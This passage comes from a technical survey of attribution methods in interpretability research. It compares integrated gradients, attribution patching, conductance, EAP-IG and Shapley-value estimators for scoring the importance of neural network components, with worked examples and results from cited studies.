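The earlier function M(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² has slope 2(1 − x), with x = 1 in the clean run and a baseline of 0. With five steps, the sample points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where the slopes are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.8, while the exact integral is 1. With m steps the average is 1 − 1/m, so the error falls to 5% at 20 steps. With one step, the method is the same as attribution patching, and the score is 0 because the only sample point is the clean run, where the slope is 0.

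The error depends on where in each interval the sample lies. The formula above uses the right end. The left end would give 1.2 with five steps, and the midpoint would give exactly 1, because the slope of this function changes at a constant rate.

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the total change in the metric and adding steps if the two aren't close. This is a good test, but it doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate, because errors in different scores can cancel.

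### Moving one component alone

The simplest way to apply the method to an internal component n is to move nothing else. Let a be its clean activation and a′ its baseline. One keeps the clean prompt, overwrites the activation with a′ + α(a − a′), and lets the later components recompute their outputs. This is a single-component path. The metric is then a function of this one activation, and completeness gives

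Σₖ IGₖ = M(clean) − M(clean, n ← a′) = −I(n),

where the sum runs over the coordinates of the activation.

With an exact integral, the score therefore equals the effect of the patch with its sign reversed, for every network, prompt and metric. But a patch takes one forward pass, while a 32-step integral takes 32 forward and 32 backward passes and still leaves a discretisation error.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a whole layer. If the baseline comes from a second input, the integrated gradients of the layer's neurons add up to the effect of patching the layer from that input. One could in principle run a causal analysis this way, but Geiger and colleagues call it inefficient.

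The calculation divides the effect among the coordinates of the activation, unless the component is a neuron, which has only one coordinate. Each coordinate of an attention head's activation gets a share, which generally differs from the effect of patching that coordinate alone.

Single-component integrated gradients can also help find bugs. If the gap between the score and the patching effect levels off above zero as steps are added, as in Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, the two calculations probably use different prompts, baselines or metrics.

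### A correlation of 0.9995

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared attribution patching with single-component integrated gradients. The main test used five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. McCann replaced each of ten components in turn with its mean activation and measured the change in the loss. Attribution patching estimates correlated with the measured changes at −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 in the five models. Estimates from integrated gradients with 32 steps correlated with them at above 0.9995 in every model.

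McCann repeated the comparison on Pythia-70m, replacing each of its six layers in turn on eight text sequences of 128 tokens. The correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. The attribution patching estimates were also ten to a hundred times too small.

The high correlations are nearly tautological, because completeness makes the prediction and the measurement the same quantity. McCann calls the result a "tautological pass". The 0.9995 correlation does show that 32 steps approximate the integral well in the small models. McCann also recommends integrated gradients as the default way to predict patch effects in a fully trained model, but anyone with enough compute to run 32 forward and backward passes per component could patch the component instead.

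McCann also tested whether integrated gradients computed in one small model could predict the effects measured in others, a prediction that could have failed. After McCann aligned the models' internal coordinates, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.69. But the ablation effects measured in the first model would have given practically the same predictions.

The low correlations for attribution patching are an informative result, since a single gradient does not have to agree or disagree with an ablation. However, they are based on very few points. With ten components, two unrelated lists have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. The evidence from the small models therefore shows no reliable relation between attribution patching and the ablation effects, but it does not show that attribution patching ranked components backwards.

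### Do gradients vanish when training converges?

McCann argues that extrapolating from the gradient fails because a trained model sits near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. But the gradient that training pushes towards zero is taken with respect to the *weights* and averaged over the training data. Attribution patching uses derivatives with respect to *activations*, which can be large on individual prompts even after training has converged.

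A one-weight model shows the difference. Its output is wa and its loss is (wa − t)². It has two training examples, both with a = 1, and their targets t are 3 and 1. The best weight is w = 2, which gives a loss of 1 on each example. The derivatives with respect to w are −2 and +2, which average to zero, as they should at a minimum. The derivatives with respect to a are −4 and +4.

If we now set a to 0, attribution patching predicts that the loss will change by +4 on the first example and −4 on the second. The true changes are +8 (from 1 to 9) and 0 (from 1 to 1). Both estimates are too low by 4, which is exactly the second-order term.

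So the activation gradients have not vanished. But the *average* estimate is 0, while the average effect of the ablation is +4, and this is no coincidence. Scaling the activation by 1% changes the output exactly as scaling the weight by 1% would, and at the minimum the average loss doesn't respond, to first order, to a change in the weight. The same argument applies to any head or MLP whose output is a weight matrix W times some vector:

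average of Σ a · ∂L/∂a = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ∂(average L)/∂Wᵢⱼ = 0,

where L is the training loss and the sum on the left runs over positions. Leaving aside weight decay, attribution patching with a zero baseline must therefore give every such component an average score of zero once training has converged, however important the component is. With a mean baseline, this also holds if the component's output includes a trained bias term.

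This probably explains the Pythia-70m result, since that model has bias terms and McCann measured the ordinary training loss on ordinary text. The small models have no biases, but their result has a simpler explanation. McCann trained them until they were almost perfectly accurate, so their loss is close to zero on nearly every example. Zero is the lowest value the loss can take, so the activation gradients do vanish there. The same happens with the KL divergence in an unaltered model.

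McCann's explanation therefore seems right for this experiment, but it doesn't apply to trained models in general. Training doesn't minimize or maximize the difference between two answers' logits on a matched pair of prompts. Attribution patching worked well for most attention heads in the fully trained Pythia-410M when Zhang and Wang tested it on specific answers. Repeating the Pythia-70m comparison with a logit difference would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of metric.

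### Moving a layer together

Single-component paths are practical only if many components can share the same runs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) scores thousands of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M by interpolating each feature's activation between its two values at ten points and averaging the gradients. When features don't depend on each other, it processes them in parallel, so computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, but not with the number of features.

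That saving is possible only if all the features of a layer move in the same run. Each feature's slope then comes from runs in which the layer's other features have moved too, so the features follow a joint path within the layer. Completeness still holds for the layer as a whole, so the features' scores, plus the score for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, add up to the effect of patching the layer's entire activation. But a single feature's score no longer has to equal the effect of patching that feature. For example, if A and B are in the same layer, each scores ½ in both the AND gate and the OR gate, and in neither gate does this match the effect of patching that feature alone.

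In Pythia-70M this seems to have done little harm. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients improved the estimates considerably. Nanda found that attribution patching performed poorly in roughly the same places in GPT-2 small.

This approach saves computation only when each layer has many components. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. Ten steps per layer take 120 forward and 120 backward passes, while patching each neuron across all positions takes 36,864 forward passes. For the model's 144 attention heads, the approach takes the same number of passes as for the neurons, but patching takes only 144 forward passes and therefore less computation.

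### Conductance: moving the input

One can save more by interpolating the network's input and letting every activation follow. A single set of m runs then gives scores for the whole network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a score of this kind called conductance. For a neuron y,

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα,

with all derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The formula follows the integrated gradient of each input and keeps the part that flows through y. Computing it in this form was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs is just the chain rule for the rate at which y changes along the path, so that

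Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂y · (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂y · (y(xᵏ) − y(xᵏ⁻¹)),

where xᵏ is the k-th point on the path. At each step, one multiplies the gradient by the distance the neuron has just moved. This is the general path formula from earlier, applied to the curved path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line.

Conductance is complete for any layer through which all the computation passes. The derivative dM/dα is then the sum of ∂M/∂y · dy/dα over the layer's neurons, and its integral is M(x) − M(x′). The scores in each such layer sum to the whole change in output, so adding scores across layers counts that change more than once. For example, let y = 2x and let the output be z = min(y, 1). When x goes from 0 to 1, the output changes by 1, and x, y and z each score 1.

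In a transformer, the heads of one layer don't form a complete set, because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier components past them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) applies conductance to edges, where the condition is easier to state. The scores add up to the total for any set of edges that separates the input from the output. The edges into the final output form such a set, one from the token embedding and one from each head and MLP.

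Even when the scores are complete, they may not predict the effects of ablations. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this on an image classifier's filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places. For each of 100 images, they selected the ten filters with the highest scores and switched off each one in turn. The Pearson correlation with the measured effects was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They consider the comparison biased towards gradient times activation, because removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient. But the comparison is still relevant to a researcher who wants to predict the effect of a single ablation. The baselines also differed, because the ablation set a filter's output to zero while conductance started from the filter's activation on a baseline image.

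Conductance did better than gradient times activation in a test of which filters carry information about an image's class. Classifiers trained on the five highest-scoring filters averaged 69% accuracy over four tasks when the filters were ranked by conductance, and 57% when they were ranked by gradient times activation.

In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons at once by resetting them to their baseline activations, then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean absolute error was 457.9 with 10 integration steps and 458.5 with 100. Gradient times activation change had an error of 457.3. More steps didn't help because the error doesn't come from approximating the integral. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores for all the neurons in the layer,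 but it doesn't guarantee that the scores of a subset add up to the change in the output when only that subset is reset.

Conductance does equal the patch effect in one important case, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each component. Each component's conductance is then exactly the change in its own function. Wu and colleagues prove this and use it to argue for conductance over the more common method, EAP-IG.

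### EAP-IG: interpolated embeddings

Hanna and colleagues developed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to find circuits. It also interpolates the input, here the token embeddings z, from the reference prompt to the clean one. Written in terms of the metric, the score of the edge from u to v is

(a_u − a′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂M(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂r(v),

where a_u and a′_u are the clean and reference outputs of u, and r(v) is the input of v. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as much computation as edge attribution patching. It also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient of that metric is zero only at the clean end of the path.

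EAP-IG takes a plain average of the gradients and multiplies it by the total change in u's output. Conductance weights each gradient by how far the output moved at that step. The two agree if the activation moves at a constant rate, but most activations inside a network don't. Suppose a component's activation is a = x², the metric is 1 − (1 − a)², and x goes from 0 to 1. The metric changes by 1, and this is the only component. Its conductance is

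∫₀¹ 2(1 − x²) · 2x dx = 1,

while the EAP-IG formula gives

1 · ∫₀¹ 2(1 − x²) dx = 4/3.

Using more steps does not remove the extra third, so EAP-IG is not complete, except for edges that leave the token embedding, which does move at a constant rate. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit whose recommended default method is EAP-IG, calls the method complete without limiting the claim to those edges. It describes a straight path between two *activations*. Integrating along such a path is complete for a layer, but Hanna and colleagues use a different path.

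The mismatch can also reverse a ranking. Wu and colleagues construct a network with two branches whose outputs add up. In the first branch, most of the activation's movement happens during a stretch where the output doesn't respond to it. The true effects of the branches are 2/3 and 1, but EAP-IG scores them at 10/9 and 1. (Their printed calculation omits a factor of 1/3 and gives 10/3 and 3, which leaves the order the same.)

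In real models the difference seems modest. Wu and colleagues replaced the EAP-IG score with conductance and searched for circuits in four models, using several random samples of 1,000 prompts per task. Conductance circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did. Both methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the benefit was in stability.

### The same gates under different paths

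A small network shows how far these scores can diverge. Let the input x go from 0 to 1, with A = x and B = x², and let the output be either the AND gate AB or the OR gate A + B − AB. Both components go from 0 to 1, as before, but B is smaller than A in between. In the table, a patch effect is positive if patching the component lowers the output.

| Score | AND: A | AND: B | AND: sum | OR: A | OR: B | OR: sum |
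|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching one component | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-component path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint path within the layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |

The output changes by 1 in both gates. Only the joint path within the layer and conductance are complete, meaning that their scores add up to this change. The patch effects add up to 2 in one gate and 0 in the other, so a score that matches them cannot be complete in either gate.

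A and B have the same role in each gate and the same values at both ends of the path, yet conductance gives B twice as much as A in the AND gate and half as much in the OR gate. This is because B rises later, when A is already on in the AND gate and has already produced most of the increase in output in the OR gate. In a language model, the order in which activations rise depends on how the network processes blends of two prompts' embeddings, such as a vector halfway between "Barcelona" and "Beijing". No real prompt contains such a vector, so part of the score may reflect computations that the model never performs in normal use.

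### EAP-GP: a path that adapts to the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object to the straight line for another reason. On the John-and-Mary task, they found the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the EAP-IG path. They argue that these saturated regions make the scores unreliable, so they use a path that follows the model's gradients instead.

The path starts at the clean activation. At each step, the method measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output for the reference activation, and moves in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

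γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the squared distance at γⱼ. The score of an edge is the average gradient of the loss along this path, multiplied by the total change in the source activation.

It isn't clear that the path needs to avoid flat regions. If the metric hardly changes over part of a path, there is little to attribute there, and an exact path integral correctly adds almost nothing. Flat regions do waste sample points when only five are used, but using more points or placing them better would solve that problem without changing the path.

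EAP-GP also does not satisfy completeness. A path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, whereas EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change, even though its path bends. Every step has length 1, so the formula does not guarantee that the path ends at the reference activation. The path also starts at the clean end, where saturation is often the problem. For example, if M(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² and the path starts at x = 1, the gradient there is zero, so the first step is undefined.

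Zhang, Dong and colleagues report that EAP-GP improved the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 models by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) did not reproduce this advantage. In two models on the John-and-Mary task, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG. EAP-GP had no public code at the time, and the paper's reimplementation used one shared path for all edges, so the original method might have done better.

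## Shapley values over heads, neurons and channels

The Shapley value averages a component's effect over many combinations of the other components. Every component is either intact or replaced by its baseline, whereas integrated gradients runs the network on blends of the intact and baseline activations. The Shapley value needs no gradients, so it works even for a metric such as accuracy that has no useful derivative.

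### The game

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members, called players. In a neural network, the players are a set N of n components. A coalition S is a set of components left intact while baselines replace the others, and its value v(S) is the metric in that run. So v(N) is the clean metric, and v(∅) is the metric with every component replaced. An intact component still computes its output from the inputs it receives, so its activation can change when earlier components are replaced.

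The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the metric rises when i joins. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weight is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. φᵢ is therefore the average change in v from switching on i when the components are switched on in a random order. In any one order, these changes add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is the same as completeness.

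Shapley proved that only this formula combines efficiency with three other properties: components that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores (symmetry), a component that never changes the metric gets zero (dummy), and the scores for the sum of two metrics are the sums of the separate scores (additivity). Researchers disagree about whether these are the right properties to require of importance scores in a neural network.

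### Three players in one attention head

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, play this game inside a single attention head. The players are its query, key and value channels, each of which carries activations from either the clean or the reference prompt. Three players form eight coalitions, and the formula for the query becomes

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)].

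As an invented example, suppose the eight coalitions have these values:

| Clean channels | none | Q | K | V | QK | QV | KV | QKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Without the clean value channel the head has nothing useful to copy, so every coalition that lacks V is worth 0. The query's score is 0 + 0 + ⅙ × 2 + ⅓ × 5 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for the key and 3 for the value channel, and the three scores add up to 6.

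Replacing one channel in the otherwise intact head gives different numbers. The value falls by 5 for the query, 3 for the key and 6 for the value channel, for a total of 14. Restoring one channel in the fully replaced head raises the value by 0 for the query, 0 for the key and 1 for the value channel. Each channel's Shapley value averages these two effects with those measured when exactly one of the other channels is clean, and here it lies between the two.

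Saurez and colleagues define the value of a coalition as how far the head's own output points along a direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one, rather than using the model's output. Only that head has to be rerun for each coalition, which keeps the calculation small, but the scores cover only the head's direct contribution and not its effects through later layers. In GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, the heads that copy the right name to the output got most of their score from queries, while the heads that steer them away from the repeated name got most of theirs from keys.

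### An average of interventions

Every v(S) is the result of an intervention that replaces all the components outside S at once. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such results. A Shapley value is an average of these differences, so it still depends on joint interventions.

Patching i alone gives one term in its Shapley value. If the baseline is the activation in the reference run, the contribution of i when it joins last is v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = −I(i), the noising effect with its sign reversed. This term has a weight of 1/n, which is 1/144 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The other 143/144 of the weight goes to contributions measured with at least one other head missing. The contribution of i when it joins first generally differs from a denoising effect, because denoising lets later components respond to the restored activation, whereas here every later component is overwritten.

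No amount of extra sampling will therefore close the gap between φᵢ and −I(i).

Computing exact Shapley values is feasible only for small games. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that the values depend on n·2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, and computing them requires 2ⁿ runs. That is 4,096 runs for 12 layers and about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. Researchers can instead sample the coalitions, which still requires intervening, or approximate the values with gradients, which does not.

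### Sampling orders

The standard estimator is permutation sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the components.
2. Start from the intact network and replace the components one by one in that order, running the network after each replacement.
3. Credit each component with the drop in the metric when it was replaced.
4. Repeat with m orders and average.

Each order takes about n runs and gives one marginal contribution for each of the n components. If a component's contributions have a standard deviation of σ, the error of their average over m orders is about σ/√m. With σ = 0.05, reducing the error to 0.001 takes 2,500 orders, or 360,000 runs for 144 heads.

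*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) made this practical for large image classifiers. Its main model, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. To remove a filter, the method replaces its output with its mean over a set of validation images. The value of a coalition is the network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. Two shortcuts reduce the number of runs.

The first is truncation. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are removed at random. When accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops running the network and sets the remaining contributions for that removal order to zero, which avoids more than 90% of the runs. This is reasonable because a broken network has little accuracy left to lose. But about nine-tenths of the contributions averaged for each filter are then zeros, and nearly all of the score comes from networks with at least 90% of their filters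 intact.

The second shortcut is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, a procedure that spends samples where they are most likely to change a decision. Ghorbani and Zou want the 100 most important filters, not an accurate value for all 17,216. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest estimate. It stops when no such filters remain, apart from a small tolerance. After t samples with variance s², the half-width of the interval is

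√(2 ln(2/δ) s²/t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted probability of error and R is the range of possible contributions, which they set to 1.

The second term makes plain sampling slow. With δ = 0.05, this term takes about 86,000 samples to fall below the tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter whose contribution never varies. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit algorithm needed 8.7% as many, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the confidence bounds are pessimistic.

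### What Neuron Shapley found

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy.

Which filters score highly depends on the metric. For a SqueezeNet that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In another test on Inception-v3, the metric was the success rate of an attack that makes the network misclassify slightly altered images, minus the accuracy on unaltered ones. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but a new attack designed against the altered network would still work.

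They ran the same tests with conductance, the gradient score that follows each activation as the input moves from a baseline:

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on carousel images without the top 10 filters for that class | 20% | 64% |
| The same without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the balanced faces without harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
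| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images afterwards (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The Shapley value did better throughout, but the test suits it. The test removes a group of filters and measures accuracy, and the Shapley value averages the effects of this kind of intervention. The two scores also differ in metric and baseline, as well as in whether they average over coalitions.

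Comparing Shapley values with single ablations comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging over coalitions. For four image classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on the class more effectively than removing those with the largest effects when ablated alone. Part of this advantage may come from the coarse metric, since Ghorbani and Zou computed the class scores on 25 images per class and accuracy therefore changes in steps of 4 percentage points. Many filters probably tied at zero when ablated alone, but averaging over many coalitions can still distinguish them.

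Ghorbani and Zou also report similar computing times, 21 hours for the Shapley values and 19 for conductance on 100 machines. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. The faster formula of Shrikumar and colleagues covers all filters in the same runs, so their 100 images with 50 steps each would take 5,000 forward and backward passes. The Shapley calculation used 3,000 orders, most of them cut off before 1,500 filters were gone, which comes to as many as 4.5 million runs on batches of 128 images. (The paper prints a total ten times as large.)

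### Finding harmful heads

A Shapley value can be negative, meaning the component lowers the metric on average. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used negative values to look for harmful heads in XLM-R Base, a multilingual transformer with 144 heads. They trained the model on a task in English only, then measured its accuracy in other languages, using 512 examples for each. To remove a head, they used a gate that sets its output to zero.

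They changed both of Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts. They stop removing heads in each order once half are gone, whatever the accuracy, because they want to know what heads do while most of the network is present. The resulting scores average over only the larger coalitions, so they are no longer exactly Shapley values and need not add up to the total change in accuracy. The bandit algorithm stops sampling a head once its confidence interval lies above zero, since that head is probably not harmful.

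Held and Yang then removed every head whose interval lay wholly below zero. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed between four and nine heads per language, and average accuracy over 15 languages rose by 1.59 percentage points without retraining. The gain was largest for Chinese, from 73.5% to 77.2%. The fifth head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for the other 14 languages. On part-of-speech tagging, seven of 13 languages had no harmful heads, while removing 18 heads raised Chinese accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%.

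Removing the same number of heads, chosen by a gradient score, mostly left accuracy unchanged. That score uses the absolute size of the gradient, so it can't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Attribution patching keeps the sign, so it would be a more informative comparison.

When Held and Yang removed heads one by one until none remained, the Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Its advantage reached 12.2 points with 44% of the heads left. The gradient ranking was better once fewer than 20% were left, but by then neither model did much better than chance. The Shapley scores took about 100 times as much computation as the gradients and several days on one graphics card.

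### Component scores in 2026

Recent work applies the Shapley value to other components and purposes, and some of it changes the cooperative game so much that it no longer involves interventions.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use Ghorbani and Zou's game and estimator in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. They train an image classifier on a series of tasks and, after each one, freeze the filters with the highest Shapley values so that later training can't overwrite them. When they split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into ten tasks, the final classifier was 41.3% accurate, higher than every other method they tested that stores no old images. They compared whole training methods, so the results don't show whether freezing filters ranked by single ablations would have protected the old tasks equally well.

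*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats the layers of a language model as players in order to remove the least useful ones. It measures the model's performance for a limited set of coalitions, trains a small neural network to predict performance for the rest, and computes Shapley values from these predictions. This avoids most runs of the language model, but the training data still come from joint interventions, and any errors in the predictions carry over into the Shapley values.

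*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The value of a set of experts is the number of times the router selects exactly that set. The router always selects the same number of experts, so smaller sets never occur, and Zhang estimates their values from how many of the observed sets contain them. Computing the score doesn't involve replacing experts or measuring changes in the output, so an expert that the router often selects could score highly even if it made no difference to the answers. Zhang says the score is not an exact Shapley value. Models reportedly stayed competitive after losing 20% or 40% of their experts, which supports using the score to choose which experts to prune but doesn't show that it measures any expert's effect.

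*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores the 704 heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, from the entropies of their attention patterns, which measure how widely each head spreads its attention. It counts only interactions between pairs of heads. The highest scores fall in layers 8 to 16, but without an intervention to measure changes in the output, they don't show how much those heads affect the model's answers.

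### Random subsets and the Banzhaf value

Coalitions can also be drawn without going through orders. Suppose each component other than i is intact with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected marginal contribution of i is then

fᵢ(t) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of t^|S| (1 − t)^(n−1−|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Several measures are special cases of this function. At t = 1 everything else is intact, so fᵢ(1) is the effect of replacing i alone. At t = ½ all coalitions are equally likely, and the result is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. The Shapley value is the average of fᵢ(t) over all t from 0 to 1, a result due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes it as

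φᵢ = ∫₀¹ fᵢ(t) dt.

For the query in the example above, f_Q(t) = 2t(1 − t) + 5t² = 2t + 3t². This gives 5 for the single replacement, 1.75 for the Banzhaf value and 1 + 1 = 2 for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf values of the key and value channels are 0.75 and 2.75. The three Banzhaf values add up to 5.25, not 6, because the Banzhaf value is not efficient.

The choice of t matters more when there are many components. If each of 144 heads is intact with probability ½, about 95% of coalitions contain between 60 and 84 heads. Inception-v3 no longer works when half of its filters are removed, so the Banzhaf value of almost every filter for accuracy would be close to zero. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so it still reflects a filter's effect in nearly complete networks.

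The subsampling method that Kramár and colleagues use to check for missed nodes belongs to the same family. Each node is replaced with probability p, which is small, and the method compares the average effect when a given node is replaced with the average effect when it isn't. They show that, as an estimate of the effect of patching a single node, this is unbiased if the nodes don't interact and has a bias proportional to p in a simple model of interactions. Apart from the sign, the method is an unbiased estimate of fᵢ(1 − p). In the AND gate, f_A(t) = t, so p = 0.1 gives 0.9, while the patch effect is 1. In the OR gate, f_A(t) = 1 − t, so the method gives 0.1, while the patch effect is 0.

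Each run of this kind helps estimate every component's score, since every component is either in the subset or out of it. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) calls this maximum sample reuse. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) points out that estimators which sample marginal contributions use each sample for only one or two components.

Reuse has a price, because the difference between two averages also contains the random variation caused by all the other components. Let s be the standard deviation of v across random half-size subsets, and σ that of one component's marginal contributions. For an error of ε, random subsets take about 4s²/ε² runs in total and permutation sampling takes about nσ²/ε². Permutation sampling therefore needs fewer runs if σ is below 2s/√n, which for 144 heads is a sixth of s. (The two methods estimate different values,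 so this compares only their noise.)

Experiments with other kinds of players are consistent with this. In *Data Banzhaf*, where the players are training examples, rankings by the Banzhaf value settled much faster than rankings by two Shapley estimators. But *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) reports no clear advantage for a Shapley estimator that reuses samples more, because permutation sampling measures each marginal contribution directly, which keeps the variance low when there are few players.

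Regression is another way to use every run for every component. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) ablates random subsets of a model's components and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which components were ablated. If the ablations are independent, each coefficient converges to the same difference of averages that subsampling computes. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits a similar model but gives very small and very large coalitions the most weight. If the fit covers all coalitions, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains in applying the method to tokens. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses regression to estimate Banzhaf values. On eight datasets, with input features as players and 20 runs per player, its estimates were closer to the exact values than those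 of two sampling methods.

### How the Shapley value relates to integrated gradients

Owen's formula resembles integrated gradients because both integrate a gradient along a straight path, but they use the gradients of different functions.

Suppose each component has a gate gᵢ, so that its output is gᵢ times the activation it computes plus (1 − gᵢ) times its baseline. M(g) is the metric as a function of all the gates. When every gate is 0 or 1, M(g) is the value of the coalition of components whose gates are 1. Integrated gradients moves all the gates together from 0 to 1 and integrates ∂M/∂gᵢ along that path. At the midpoint, it runs the network once with every component's output halfway between its computed activation and its baseline.

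The Shapley value integrates the gradient of another function, the multilinear extension of the game:

F(g) = Σ over S ⊆ N of [Π over j ∈ S of gⱼ] · [Π over j ∉ S of (1 − gⱼ)] · v(S).

F is the expected metric if each component j is intact with probability gⱼ. Its derivative with respect to gᵢ, with all the gates at t, is fᵢ(t). Halfway along the path, F is an average over runs in which each component is either fully intact or fully replaced. M and F agree whenever all the gates are 0 or 1, but they can differ elsewhere.

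Take M = a²b, with a and b both going from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives

a: ∫₀¹ 2t·t dt = 2/3, and b: ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3.

For the Shapley value, the metric is 1 if both components are intact and 0 otherwise. This is the AND gate, F = ab, so each component gets 1/2. More integration steps can't bring the 2/3 from integrated gradients closer to 1/2, because integrated gradients, unlike the Shapley value, also depends on how the metric behaves at intermediate activations.

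*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ with a baseline of 0 and inputs of 5 and 1, where the total attribution is 216. Integrated gradients divides this in proportion to the inputs, giving 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second. These contributions are 125 and 215 for x₁ and 1 and 91 for x₂, so the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

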